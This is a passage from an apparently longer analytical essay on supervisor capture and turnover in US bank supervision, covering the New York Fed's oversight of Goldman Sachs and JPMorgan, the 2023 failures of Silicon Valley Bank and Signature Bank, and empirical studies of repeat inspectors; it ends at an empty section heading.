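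At JPMorgan Chase, which had $2.4 trillion in assets and more than 2,000 legal entities in 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised the national bank and the New York Fed supervised the group. The law required the Federal Reserve to rely on the OCC's work as far as possible. Both agencies kept on-site teams, which shared office space. These details come from *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), an evaluation by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

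Much of an on-site team's work is "continuous monitoring", in which examiners meet the bank's managers and read its internal reports and audits without opening a formal examination. They therefore depend heavily on what managers choose to explain. New York Fed staff disagreed about what monitoring should produce, and one told the Federal Reserve OIG that it could mean "20 different things to 20 different people".

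Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies in September 2008, during the financial crisis, so the New York Fed had to set up a team to supervise each and had much to learn about both. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) gives the planned growth in supervision staff as 18.2 per cent, or about 97 people, nearly all of them hired in 2009. By 2014 the department had grown from 520 people to 700. The New York Fed also assigned risk specialists, who had previously only given advice on request, to the teams at individual banks.

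The rapid hiring brought in many recruits from the industry, and the memorandum cautions that such people may need time to develop a supervisor's perspective. Veltrop and de Haan's Dutch survey supports that concern.

### Beim's report

In late spring 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim to work out what it should learn from the financial crisis. Beim was a Columbia Business School professor who had spent 24 years as an investment banker. He worked through the summer with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents, and they interviewed other staff together. The report was confidential, which gave people some reason to speak freely. The official commission on the crisis later obtained it by subpoena and posted it online. Beim told a Senate hearing in November 2014 that the report consisted largely of the officers' and witnesses' own words. The transcript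 is in the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015).

The group found that officers deferred to their superiors, "similar to an army", and that the whole organisation deferred to the banks. Many interviewees described a fear of speaking up. Managers sought consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that weakened them, according to Common Dreams (2014). One supervisor said he saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. If he was right, moving examiners after several years is too late to prevent it.

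Beim (2014) distinguishes two forms of capture in *Testimony of David O. Beim*. In the strong form, a regulator gives companies a benefit they want, such as protection from competition. In the weak form, rules that companies dislike stay in place but the regulator enforces them timidly. His group found a great deal of the weak form, but no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

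Part of Beim's explanation is that supervisors can demand data from a bank, but they also need its staff to explain what the data mean and the strategy behind a trade. He believes that supervisors get these insights only if the relationship is collaborative, because a bank that feels attacked provides only the facts. American military advisers made much the same argument for rapport.

Beim's experience only partly supports this. Around 1980, when he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed politely asked him to explain swaps, then a new type of financial contract. He readily spent several hours doing so, but the officials came away with only an elementary understanding. Friendly relations had secured disclosure, but the officials lacked the experience to make full use of it. Deference may have brought the New York Fed more information in later years too, but Beim's group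 found in its 2009 report that supervisors had noticed many potential problems before the crisis without raising the alarm or acting, a passage Senator Elizabeth Warren read out at the hearing.

Beim gives more weight to careers. Banks pay better than government agencies, and he thinks all bright mid-career regulators have some hope of an offer from one. His example is Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs and left for GE Capital in 2013. Silva's later job doesn't show what he was thinking while he supervised Goldman, and he had by then worked at the Fed for some twenty years. He had also been one of the eight officers who helped Beim write the report, yet others still accused him of the problem it described.

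### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Carmen Segarra joined Silva's team in autumn 2011 as a legal and compliance specialist. The New York Fed dismissed her about seven months later, in May 2012. She had secretly recorded some 46 hours of conversations with colleagues, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts.

In one deal, Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander to "artificially enhance its capital position", as Silva put it. He thought the deal "legal but shady". In the recordings he tells colleagues that he will press Goldman hard, but by Beim's account he was very timid when they met the firm. Afterwards, an examiner suggested that the team should avoid discouraging Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. This was again the argument for collaboration, used here to soften criticism of a deal that Goldman had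 already disclosed.

Dudley defended the team's handling of the deal at the hearing. The New York Fed's lawyers had found the deal legal, and the Bank of Spain had no objection. The New York Fed also made Goldman tell Santander that American supervisors had not approved the deal, and show that it had not implied such approval in other cases. But Dudley didn't know whether anyone had informed the European banking authority, whose capital standards Warren said the deal was meant to evade.

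In the other episode, Segarra found that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and Silva and other senior supervisors wanted her to change the finding. According to Dudley, they and a committee that included officials from outside New York had concluded that a policy did exist, and they wanted her to examine whether it was any good. Segarra sued in October 2013, claiming that the New York Fed had dismissed her for refusing to change the finding. The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its supervision and said it based personnel decisions only on performance.

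A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014, and an appeals court upheld the decision the following year. The whistleblower statute required a violation of a law or regulation, and the judge held that the supervisory guidance Segarra accused Goldman of breaching was neither. No court therefore decided whether Goldman had an adequate policy or why Segarra lost her job.

The recordings document what people said, and nobody disputes that the Santander deal went ahead or that Segarra's superiors disagreed with her. It is harder to establish how typical the extracts are. Dudley objected that about ten minutes of the 46 hours had been broadcast and that he could not hear the rest. His complaint is reasonable, because journalists choose the most striking passages. Warren answered that doing the job properly most of the time would not excuse the conduct in those ten minutes. Both points can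 be true. The recordings are much better evidence of how the team talked about Goldman than of why Segarra was dismissed.

Segarra and Silva differed in training, temperament and responsibility as well as experience, and a newcomer can misread a firm's policies, so the case is not clearly one of a newcomer noticing what a veteran had learned to accept. Daily contact with bankers was also not the only pressure on Silva. He felt that the New York Fed's general counsel, who worked at headquarters, had "reined in" his concerns about Santander. Beim's report had described this kind of pressure from within the organisation, which also made advisers in Vietnam cautious about what they wrote.

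### The London Whale

Events at JPMorgan in 2012 suggest the opposite danger, that supervisors may know too little about a bank. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that had not been lent out. It also ran a smaller portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The face value of that portfolio, after offsetting opposite positions, grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of the year and $157 billion by March 2012. In April newspapers reported the positions and called the trader responsible the "London Whale". The portfolio had lost more than $6 billion by the end of the year. JPMorgan still earned $21.3 billion that year, and its solvency was never in danger.

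Federal Reserve employees learned from the newspapers how significant the trading was. The Federal Reserve OIG found that supervisors had wanted on three occasions to examine the unit.

| Date | Proposed work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Review of the unit's trading with the bank's own money | The team monitored the unit instead, after guidance to reconsider priorities |
| August 2009 | Full examination, after large staff changes among the unit's risk managers | The team left it out of its plans, and auditors found no written reason |
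| September 2010 | Examination of the unit's governance and risk management | A central committee asked teams to reassess their plans that December, and no examination followed |

New York Fed staff were busy with failing banks, and JPMorgan was in better condition than its rivals, so the team supervising JPMorgan found it hard to argue for more people. Davis-Besse had similarly received fewer inspection hours because of its good rating. The team also relied, too heavily in the OIG's view, on a review by JPMorgan's internal auditors that had finished before Federal Reserve staff recommended the full examination in 2009.

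The more serious criticism is that the New York Fed never discussed any of the three proposals with the OCC. New York Fed staff called their OCC counterparts "territorial" and said that the OCC had refused to let them join one of its examinations of the unit. The OCC concentrated on the unit's main investment portfolio, which had grown from $70 billion to $350 billion, and paid less attention to the derivatives. Sharing premises may help examiners talk to bankers, but these two teams worked in the same offices throughout and still didn't tell each other their concerns.

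The New York Fed disputed much of this, replying that the OCC's examinations and quarterly reports had repeatedly described the unit's controls as sound and that it had no reason to doubt them. The OIG answered that the staff changes in 2009, among other things, gave the New York Fed reason for doubt. But the OIG accepted that it couldn't predict whether any of the examinations would have uncovered the weaknesses behind the losses.

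### What the change of team cost

In summer 2011 the New York Fed reorganised its supervisors and replaced all but two members of the team supervising JPMorgan. Neither of the two had worked on the investment office's governance or market risk. The new leader was more senior and had dealt with JPMorgan before, but some of the new staff had never supervised a bank, and they struggled to judge which problems to report to their managers. The handover took about six weeks, although the old team remained available for questions.

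A senior OCC examiner told the auditors that it had taken about 18 months to become knowledgeable about JPMorgan, even after joining an established team. On that estimate, the new supervisors would have known the bank well by about January 2013, but newspapers reported the trades in April 2012, halfway through that period. Another OCC interviewee said that the New York Fed had in effect started again, holding general introductory meetings with the bank while the OCC had to arrange its own meetings to discuss detail.

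This is the strongest documented case against turnover among the banks considered so far, but the dates limit what it can prove. The old team had let all three proposals lapse before it was replaced, and most of the portfolio's growth in 2011 came in the first half of the year, while that team was still in place. The Federal Reserve OIG lists the reorganisation among the reasons the examinations did not happen, but in its reply to the New York Fed's objections it denies that the report blames the reorganisation for cancelling any of them. It is more defensible to say that the change made it less likely that anyone would revive the proposals when the portfolio tripled in early 2012.

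Even that is uncertain. From November 2011 until February or March 2012, the new team spent much of its time on a Federal Reserve-wide test of whether large banks had enough capital to survive a severe shock, and an experienced team with the same orders might also have neglected the investment office. The test was useful, since it showed that JPMorgan could withstand losses about four and a half times those from the trades.

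The New York Fed's change of team was far more abrupt than ordinary rotation. If ten examiners serve staggered five-year terms, two leave each year and eight can brief their replacements. In 2011 nearly everyone left together. One official suggested staggering departures in future. The auditors also noticed that both teams depended heavily on a few specialists, and that interviewees kept referring them to the same person for questions about the investment office. Losing one such specialist could therefore do much of the damage that the reorganisation did.

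JPMorgan's investment office also changed chief risk officers in January 2012, and traders exceeded several risk limits while the new officer settled in over the next three months. The bank's supervisors and the unit's chief risk officer were therefore all fairly new to their jobs when the positions grew fastest.

The evidence has some gaps. The OIG interviewed more than 35 officials but nobody from JPMorgan. Interviews with New York Fed staff began in May 2013, almost a year after the first request, and lawyers from a private firm attended them all. The published copy has long redactions, including most of the passage assessing the new team's work.

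Another explanation is conflict within the new team, which ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* describes. In Beim's summary of the story in his testimony, a senior supervisor blocked the New York Fed's own risk specialists from investigating the trades because she did not want to hear bad news about the bank. If this is accurate, some members of the new team understood enough to be worried, and the failure came at the reporting stage. Beim relied on the press for this account and did not investigate it himself. The two explanations are compatible, because a supervisor new to a bank may find it easier to dismiss a warning whose history she doesn't know.

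### Rotation and the revolving door

The New York Fed responded to criticism mainly by keeping its rotation rule and adding other safeguards. Dudley told the Senate Banking Committee that examiners must move to another institution after three to five years. If it takes 18 months to learn a bank, an examiner has 18 useful months left when leaving after three years and 42 when leaving after five. That is a large gain to weigh against the risk of two more years of familiarity.

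Rotation is less disruptive for bank examiners than for nuclear inspectors. Most of the banks the New York Fed supervises have offices in the same city, so an examiner can change banks without moving home. The department's average length of service was more than nine years in 2014, despite heavy recruitment, which suggests that the New York Fed could rotate people without losing them. Turnover among a bank's examiners is a separate problem from turnover at the supervisory agency, though the supervisors' record before the bank failures of 2023 shows that both matter.

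Beim doubts that rotation solves the underlying problem. He describes regulators and bankers as a single community whose members know and talk about one another. An examiner who moves from Goldman to Morgan Stanley stays in that community, and any of its banks might later offer them a job. He therefore wants Congress to bar regulators from working for any bank for three years after they leave. The rules that Dudley described were much narrower. For one year after leaving, senior supervisors could not take pay from a firm they had supervised. More junior examiners could join such a firm at once, subject to a review of their past work for bias.

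The day before the hearing, the press reported that a New York Fed employee had passed confidential information to a former colleague at Goldman. This supports Beim's account of a community, though it concerns a leak to a bank and not leniency towards one. Beim doesn't discuss in his testimony how a three-year ban would affect hiring. The New York Fed needed people who understood derivatives and market risk, and some of them would probably refuse a job that closed off their previous career.

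Dudley's other measures were meant to reduce the influence of any one examiner's loyalties. The New York Fed began to count speaking up in examiners' annual reviews, and compared banks with one another more often. Important decisions went to a committee for the whole Federal Reserve, on which New York had three of sixteen members. Beim called this centralisation a mistake because he wanted to give junior officers more responsibility. The experience at JPMorgan partly supports his objection, since central priorities displaced the planned work on the investment office. But a committee that sees thirteen firms can notice when one team is unusually lenient, which the team itself is unlikely to notice.

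### Moving examiners out of the banks

Rotation limits how long an examiner knows the same bankers, and physical separation reduces their daily contact. The mildest form of separation gives examiners their own floor inside the bank, where they can discuss findings in private and eat lunch with colleagues from their own agency. They can still walk upstairs to ask a question, but they can also still have awkward encounters in the lift with managers whose units they have just criticised.

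The New York Fed went a little further by requiring its teams to spend more time at its headquarters. Dudley presented this as a way to improve communication between examiners and senior managers. It should help keep findings from getting lost between the two, as happened at Davis-Besse. It also exposes examiners to more of the pressure for consensus that Beim found inside the New York Fed.

The OCC planned a larger change after an outside review in 2013 questioned basing examiners inside banks. It set out to move its examiners into its own offices, but halted the move in 2017. Kwak's argument about cultural capture could support such a move. But supervisors need time to learn a bank as complex as JPMorgan, and they learn it through casual conversations, which could be reasons to keep them on site.

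The cases here don't settle the dispute. Silva's team worked inside Goldman and was timid towards it, but the New York Fed's lawyers worked elsewhere and were no bolder. JPMorgan's supervisors were on site and still missed the trades made by a London desk. An examiner in New York would have seen those trades mainly in reports, which could also be read outside the bank. Where the examiner sits probably matters more when the important information is something said in conversation than when it is a figure. Because the move was halted, the OCC lost the chance to compare what its examiners learned before and after they left the banks.

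### GAO's review of the safeguards

GAO examined whether the Federal Reserve was following its own policies between 2011 and 2016. It interviewed examiners individually and in focus groups, reviewed internal evaluations, and collected data on conflicts of interest and previous employment at the four Reserve Banks that supervised the largest firms. GAO approved of parts of the design, including shared oversight by the Board in Washington, which made decisions more transparent, and the ways staff could take their views directly to Board officials.

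GAO was more critical of how the Federal Reserve carried out its policies. Weak guidance and monitoring meant the Board could not be sure that the four Reserve Banks applied the safeguards consistently. The Board had only begun in 2017 to build a system for managing risks, including capture, across the whole organisation, and had not yet worked out how to identify and assess them. The Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's six recommendations, but described work under way to address them.

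These findings concern procedures and don't show whether examiners were lenient or strict. GAO's most useful finding was that the Federal Reserve did not systematically collect data on where its examiners had worked before they joined or where they went afterwards. Without those records, it could not fully enforce its restrictions on examiners moving to the industry, and nobody could test Beim's suspicion by comparing the past findings of examiners who later joined banks with those of colleagues who stayed.

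## Supervisor turnover before the bank failures of 2023

The New York Fed replaced nearly its whole JPMorgan team in 2011, and the bank easily survived the trading losses that followed. Silicon Valley Bank in California and Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days apart in March 2023, were less able to absorb losses than JPMorgan. A new team had taken over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank less than two years earlier, and Signature's team had at least one vacancy most of the time. The agencies supervising the two banks reviewed their own work within weeks, so there is a detailed record of what the supervisors knew and what they did about it.

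Both banks had grown quickly on deposits above the $250,000 that the government insures. Customers with uninsured money have good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had also invested much of its money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank. The panic spread to Signature, which regulators closed on 12 March.

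American supervisors grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on six subjects, including management and liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it). An overall grade of 3 or worse normally leads to enforcement action, so examiners convey how serious their findings are mainly through grades.

### Silicon Valley Bank's change of team

For years the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco used a lead supervisor and three or four dedicated staff to supervise Silicon Valley Bank, under the Federal Reserve's lighter programme for banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), this team spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, while the bank's assets rose from almost $70 billion to $113 billion. Hours per billion dollars of assets fell from about 113 to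 61. A new team spent 24,719 hours in 2022, but the bank had grown so much that this only restored the 2019 ratio.

The supervisors also had a computer model, built for small community banks, to help them divide their time. The recommended time for liquidity was 50 hours for both 2019 and 2020, about 1 per cent of the total. The supervisors spent more hours overall than recommended, but several told the OIG that they felt bound by the model. During the pandemic the Federal Reserve rated the bank a low priority and cancelled five examinations.

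The bank passed $100 billion in assets at the end of 2020, but nobody had a defined plan for handing it over to a new supervisory team. Senior officials worried that preparing early would look like imposing large-bank rules on a smaller bank. The San Francisco Fed asked for twelve more people in March 2021, and the Board in Washington approved half in May and half in June. The new team's leader started recruiting in June, and the old team handed over in July after finishing its annual ratings. The bank's assets had reached $209 billion by the end of 2021, while the new team was still forming. The OIG considered the team fully staffed by August 2022, but the Federal Reserve counted only 15 of a planned 20 full-time staff that December.

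### The inherited rating

In its last ratings, issued in May 2021, the old team gave the bank a 1 for liquidity and a 2 both for management and overall. The team had noticed weaknesses in risk management but kept the management rating because the bank's finances were strong. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls this "a backward-looking perspective". (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.) The NRC's confidence in Davis-Besse had similarly rested on past performance.

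The new team was quicker to see the problem. It began examining liquidity in August 2021 and by November had issued six findings of basic faults, such as poorly designed stress tests. It proposed a lower liquidity rating and considered lowering the management ratings as well. But the old team had rated the bank only a few months before, and the new team, its colleagues in San Francisco and Board staff decided they needed more evidence to overturn those ratings. They postponed the new ratings by six months, and the bank did not receive a lower rating until August 2022.

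The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review concludes that the earlier rating "set the default view" of a solid firm and made downgrades harder. This is an unusual problem for turnover to cause. New advisers in Vietnam suffered from not knowing what their predecessors had done, but these supervisors gave too much weight to their predecessors' rating. Within four months, the new team took the fresh look that advocates of rotation hope for. It had little effect because the team had to justify changing the rating, whereas the old team had never had to justify keeping it. One remedy would be for ratings to lapse when a new team takes over, so that the team has to justify whatever rating it gives.

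Turnover only partly explains the delay. Interviewees also described pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this, and *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, on the blog bankregblog, called such conclusions both the most interesting and the most nebulous in the review. In one concrete example from before the handover, the old team told the bank in February 2021 to expect enforcement action over its computer systems, then dropped the matter, partly because staff thought policymakers would not pursue it.

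### Findings without consequences

The table shows how long the supervisors knew about some of the bank's weaknesses.

| Date | What supervisors had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Basic faults in managing liquidity | Issued six findings but postponed the ratings |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three findings requiring immediate action |
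| August 2022 | The same weaknesses | Lowered the ratings and planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Unreliable forecasts of the effect of interest rates | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade for early 2023 |
| December 2022 | Liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession | Sent a memo to senior officials in San Francisco and Washington |
| February 2023 | Unrealised losses equal to 110 per cent of the bank's capital | Used the bank as an example in a briefing to the Board |

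When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The enforcement agreement was still a draft after more than seven months. It had to pass between the San Francisco Fed, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and California's state regulator, and they also waited to see whether further examinations would add to it. Beim had described the same preference for consensus at the New York Fed. Examiners had found the weaknesses in the bank's management, but the ratings understated them, and the delays came in reporting the problems and passing them on.

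Supervisors were slower to recognise the risk that caused the bank to fail. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed faults in how it managed interest rate risk but passed them on only as advice or spoken remarks. In June 2022 the Board's surveillance staff, who monitor data from all banks, listed it among those with the largest unrealised losses, but the San Francisco team did not change its plans. In its August letter to the bank, the team even treated the 64 per cent of assets held in cash and fixed-income securities as reassuring, although the bonds among them were losing value. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a January 2023 meeting at which staff thought the liquidity rating might still move up or down.

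A quicker downgrade might not have saved the bank. If the team had lowered the ratings in November 2021 and the agreement had then taken seven months, it would have arrived in June 2022, three months after interest rates began to rise. The bank might then have kept its hedges against higher rates, which it removed that year. But its managers had responded to failed stress tests by adopting milder assumptions. In his covering letter to the Federal Reserve's review (2023), Michael Barr, the Board's vice chair for supervision, concluded that supervisors needed more "speed, force, and agility".

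### Signature's empty posts

The FDIC supervised Signature jointly with New York's state regulator and assigned it a dedicated team (FDIC, 2023). The team had three authorised posts in 2017 and seven in 2022. Seventeen people held these posts between 2017 and March 2023, not counting temporary help, and at least one post was empty 60 per cent of the time. Even if every post had always been full, the average stay would have been less than two years. Officials said that it took at least six months to get to know a bank like Signature.

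The team leader's five-year contract expired at the end of 2021. The FDIC advertised the job twice and found no qualified applicant, so a supervisor did it alongside his own job for most of 2022. Elsewhere in the New York region, an average of 40 per cent of the 61 large-bank posts were vacant or filled by temporary staff after 2020. Officials blamed the cost of living, better pay at other employers, and easier jobs within the FDIC. The FDIC has since dropped the requirement for team leaders to commit to one bank for five years, because it put applicants off.

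The FDIC completed at least 93 per cent of its planned examination hours in every year but 2018, because examiners from elsewhere filled the gaps. But these examiners had to learn about the bank first, and one official said that some reviews took longer than they would have with a settled team. The dedicated team also kept no formal log of its open recommendations until late 2022, although its members changed so often that it badly needed the kind of written record Hickey had recommended for advisers.

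The FDIC cancelled or postponed 14 of the 49 reviews planned for 2017 to 2021, usually because it lacked staff. One of these, in the 2020 cycle, was to cover lending to private equity firms. The bank's loans to such funds grew from $4 billion at the start of 2020 to $31 billion by mid-2022. During its last weekend, the bank tried to borrow against these loans, but the New York Fed would not accept them as collateral. Examiners might not have foreseen this even with the review, but without it they lost a chance to look closely at the fastest-growing part of the bank.

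Examiners' skill mattered as well as their continuity. In 2022 the FDIC brought in experienced examiners who were new to Signature to review its governance, and they found fundamental weaknesses that officials thought earlier teams had probably missed. Tenure alone is therefore a poor guide to what an examiner will notice. The earlier teams' work had also often needed substantial rewriting, which delayed the reports.

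### Late reports to a dismissive bank

The annual examination report should generally reach a bank within 150 days of the end of the year it covers. Signature's report for 2020 took 323 days and its report for 2021 took 347, about twice the median for comparable banks. Of 36 letters about individual reviews, 17 went out 250 days or more after the review began. The FDIC OIG (2023) also criticised the repeated delays. New York's state regulator blamed similar delays on its own lack of staff, according to Bloomberg's *FDIC Says Signature Oversight Hampered by Lack of New York Staff* (2023). The state regulator therefore could not make up for the FDIC's shortages.

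The governance review shows how a delay could weaken a finding. Examiners told Signature's managers and several directors about the weaknesses in May 2022. Regional managers held back the letter on those weaknesses because the 2021 annual report was still unfinished. That report went out in December 2022 and described the board and management as satisfactory. The critical letter followed about 40 days later. Two directors complained that the bank's executives had given them a milder account of the May meeting. Signature's reply was due on 9 March 2023, but the bank asked for more time and failed three days after the deadline.

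FDIC staff described Signature's executives as "generally dismissive" of the findings. When deposits from cryptocurrency firms exceeded its limit of 10 per cent in 2021, the bank raised the limit to 35 per cent. Examiners gave the executives a paper about two banks that had failed in 2008 with many uninsured deposits, and the executives explained why they thought Signature was different. The bank's president was still rejecting such concerns at noon on 10 March 2023, hours before the run began.

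Signature might have found a stable team of examiners harder to dismiss, but its examiners also worked off site from March 2020 to September 2022 because of the pandemic, while the bank more than doubled in size. The effects of turnover and distance are therefore impossible to separate. Examiners did find more weaknesses by meeting managers more often in 2022.

The examiners had warned about uninsured deposits in every annual report since at least 2017, and they lowered the liquidity grade to 3 in 2019. But the FDIC kept the management grade at 2 until the day before the bank closed, and its review concluded that the agency should have lowered that grade in the second half of 2021. That would probably have lowered the overall grade to 3 and opened the way to enforcement.

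### Overruled examiners and case managers

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) examined how all three federal supervisors decide when to escalate a concern, drawing on interviews with 109 examiners. For two of the four FDIC-supervised banks it chose for interviews, examiners said managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting the team. One team leader did not learn that some findings were gone until the final report went to the bank. In another case managers added a violation without explaining it, so the changes did not always favour the bank.

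GAO recommended that the FDIC hold formal meetings at which managers, examiners and specialists discuss findings before anyone changes them, as the Federal Reserve and the OCC do. The FDIC generally agreed. These meetings make it harder to remove a finding quietly, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also held them and used them to postpone a downgrade. The OCC's practice seems better, because its examiners must record why a proposed finding was left out, and the agency aims to present enforcement actions within 180 days of the start of an examination.

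GAO was also concerned about the FDIC's case managers, who work from regional offices, review examination reports and coordinate communication with the bank. The Federal Reserve and the OCC move people in similar roles every five years, but the FDIC sets no such limit. Examiners told GAO about biased behaviour by case managers, including possibly improper informal meetings with banks.

The FDIC rejected a rotation rule for case managers. Its officials said that its existing five-year rule covers people, such as team leaders, who lead the examination of one bank and deal with its staff on site, and that case managers don't meet those criteria. GAO stood by its recommendation, replying that case managers don't always work on site but have enough authority and contact with a bank's managers to create the same risk.

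GAO has the better argument, though its evidence is thin. It had accounts from a few banks and did not compare long-serving case managers with new ones. But where examiners change as often as they did at Signature, a case manager who stays may become the only person who remembers the bank's history, while also deciding what happens to the examiners' drafts. Rotation would be fairly easy to arrange, as at the New York Fed, because the FDIC's New York region had 13 banks under continuous examination that case managers could swap. Swaps should not coincide with a change of team leader.

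### Cutting supervision staff in Washington

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 per cent. Both supporters and opponents of the cut can cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Supporters can point out that supervisors spent far more hours on the bank in 2022 and still did not act in time, partly because so many people in Washington had to agree. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners' directives were neither prioritised nor properly aimed at the financial risks that caused the failure. If so, more people doing the same work would not have helped much.

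The case against the cut is that supervision was already thinly staffed. Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3 per cent. The Board's staff in Washington also did some of the most useful work on Silicon Valley Bank, because its surveillance analysts could compare the bank's losses with those of other banks. The examiners in San Francisco were slow to use that comparison, but it gave them an additional warning.

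The effect of the job cuts therefore depends largely on whose jobs go. Removing a layer of approval could speed up a downgrade if the San Francisco Fed and the other Reserve Banks can then act alone. If they still need Washington's agreement, fewer people there will have to handle the same number of requests, and drafts like the one for Silicon Valley Bank could take even longer.

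## Studies that measured repeat inspectors and distance

The bank failures of 2023 and the corrosion at Davis-Besse each had several causes, and nobody can rerun them with only one thing changed. Cases like these show how a finding got lost, but not how much an inspector's length of service matters on average.

Large sets of inspection records can come closer to separating the effect of an inspector's familiarity with a site from the effect of repairs, because different people inspect the same site over time. This requires reports from both a returning inspector and a newcomer at about the same time. Suppose a newcomer to a factory spots eight of its ten faults and the managers fix those eight. By the next visit four new faults have appeared, so there are six. If the same inspector returns and reports three, her count has fallen by five. An equally sharp second newcomer would have spotted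 80 per cent of the six, or about five. Repairs therefore account for roughly three of the fall and her familiarity with the factory for roughly two.

Inspectors also differ in strictness. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) grouped restaurant inspectors with similar habits and looked at restaurants visited by more than one group, as most were over four years. Inspectors from one group often found critical violations where someone from another had just found none, and the reverse was much rarer. If a strict inspector replaces a lenient one, the resulting rise in violations is not caused by the inspector being new to the site. A good study therefore has to allow for differences between sites, between inspectors and between a site's earlier and later visits.

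### New and returning inspectors

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied the private auditors who check working conditions at multinational companies' suppliers. One large auditing company gave them records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Their model compares different audits of the same factory and controls for how many audits it had already had.

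Audit teams recorded 4 per cent fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before (about 6.2, against an average of 6.5). They also recorded about 2.2 fewer violations at a factory's third audit than at its first, regardless of who carried it out. Simply comparing first and third audits would therefore overestimate the effect of auditors' familiarity with a factory several times over.

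The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so returning auditors are unlikely to have gone mainly to the best factories. The 4 per cent figure may be an underestimate, because a team counted as returning even if only one member had been there before, and most teams had at least two members. The records begin in 2004, so some auditors counted as new may have visited before then. The records contain only what auditors wrote down, so Short and colleagues could not tell whether returning auditors overlooked violations or chose not to record them.

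A later Harvard Business School summary of Short and Toffel's work recommends unannounced visits and auditors who are new to the factory. The 2016 results give more support to using new auditors than to unannounced visits. Unannounced audits recorded only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a larger effect among restaurant inspectors in Florida. After they adjusted for differences in inspectors' strictness, an inspector new to a restaurant reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. This is persuasive because the newcomer arrives after the second visit, when any repairs should have left less to find.

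Conditions at a restaurant can worsen between visits, and the estimate depends on how well the model accounts for each inspector's strictness. Finding more violations also doesn't always mean the inspection was better. Short and colleagues cite earlier research that describes new government inspectors as nit-picking because they lack the confidence to judge which breaches are dangerous. To tell whether the extra violations matter, researchers need to know what happened at the site afterwards.

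### Inspections and later recalls

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, linked US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants to later product recalls. Their data for 2000 to 2006 contain 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls. In 1,570 of the inspections, the investigator had inspected the plant before. The researchers estimated how the recall hazard, meaning the chance of a recall at any given time, varied with the inspection result and the investigator's experience. They controlled for the firm, its sales, its number of products and its earlier recalls.

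Plants with a clean inspection result had a later recall hazard about 27 per cent lower than plants whose result led to official action, but each further visit by the same investigator removed about half of that difference. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017) that an investigator's results were "highly predictive" on a first visit and much less so on repeat visits.

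According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, the hazard was also 21 per cent higher when the same investigator inspected a plant for the second time and 57 per cent higher after the third. An investigator's experience at other plants had almost no effect on the hazard, so the problem seems to come from knowing the particular plant rather than from growing tired of the job.

The result could be misleading if the FDA tends to send the same person back to troubled plants, which would have more recalls anyway. The study's appendix offers some reassurance, since neither a plant's previous result nor its recent recalls predicted how often an investigator had been there before. Plants making devices that needed the strictest form of approval did get more repeat visits, but the model allows for that. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a cautious firm may recall a product that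 another would leave on sale.

### Repairs, dulled attention or leniency

A returning inspector may find less because the site has fixed its problems. This clearly happens, since violations at the supplier factories fell from one audit to the next regardless of who did the audit, although some factories may have learned what to hide. But repairs can't explain why new inspectors in Florida found more than the inspectors before them, or why device plants had more recalls after visits by returning inspectors.

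Dulled attention and leniency are harder to tell apart. Jin and Lee think attention is the likelier cause. Ball and colleagues found that returning investigators were about as likely as new ones to give a plant the most serious result, so they were apparently not sparing firms in the most visible way. Yet the returning investigators' results predicted less. They may have rechecked last year's problems and given less thought to the rest of the plant, as Short and colleagues expected of returning auditors. However, the study's margin of error allows for a fall of nearly a fifth in the odds of a serious result, so there may have been some leniency.

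Another reason not to dismiss leniency is that, at the supplier factories, audits paid for by the factory or its agents recorded 8 per cent fewer violations than audits paid for by the buyer. This is twice the effect of a returning team member, and it's hard to see why the source of the money would affect what auditors notice rather than what they record.

The remedy depends on the cause. An inspector who protects friends needs to be moved elsewhere or supervised more closely. If the inspector's attention has dulled, it may be enough for a colleague to visit between the inspector's own visits.

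### Where experience helped

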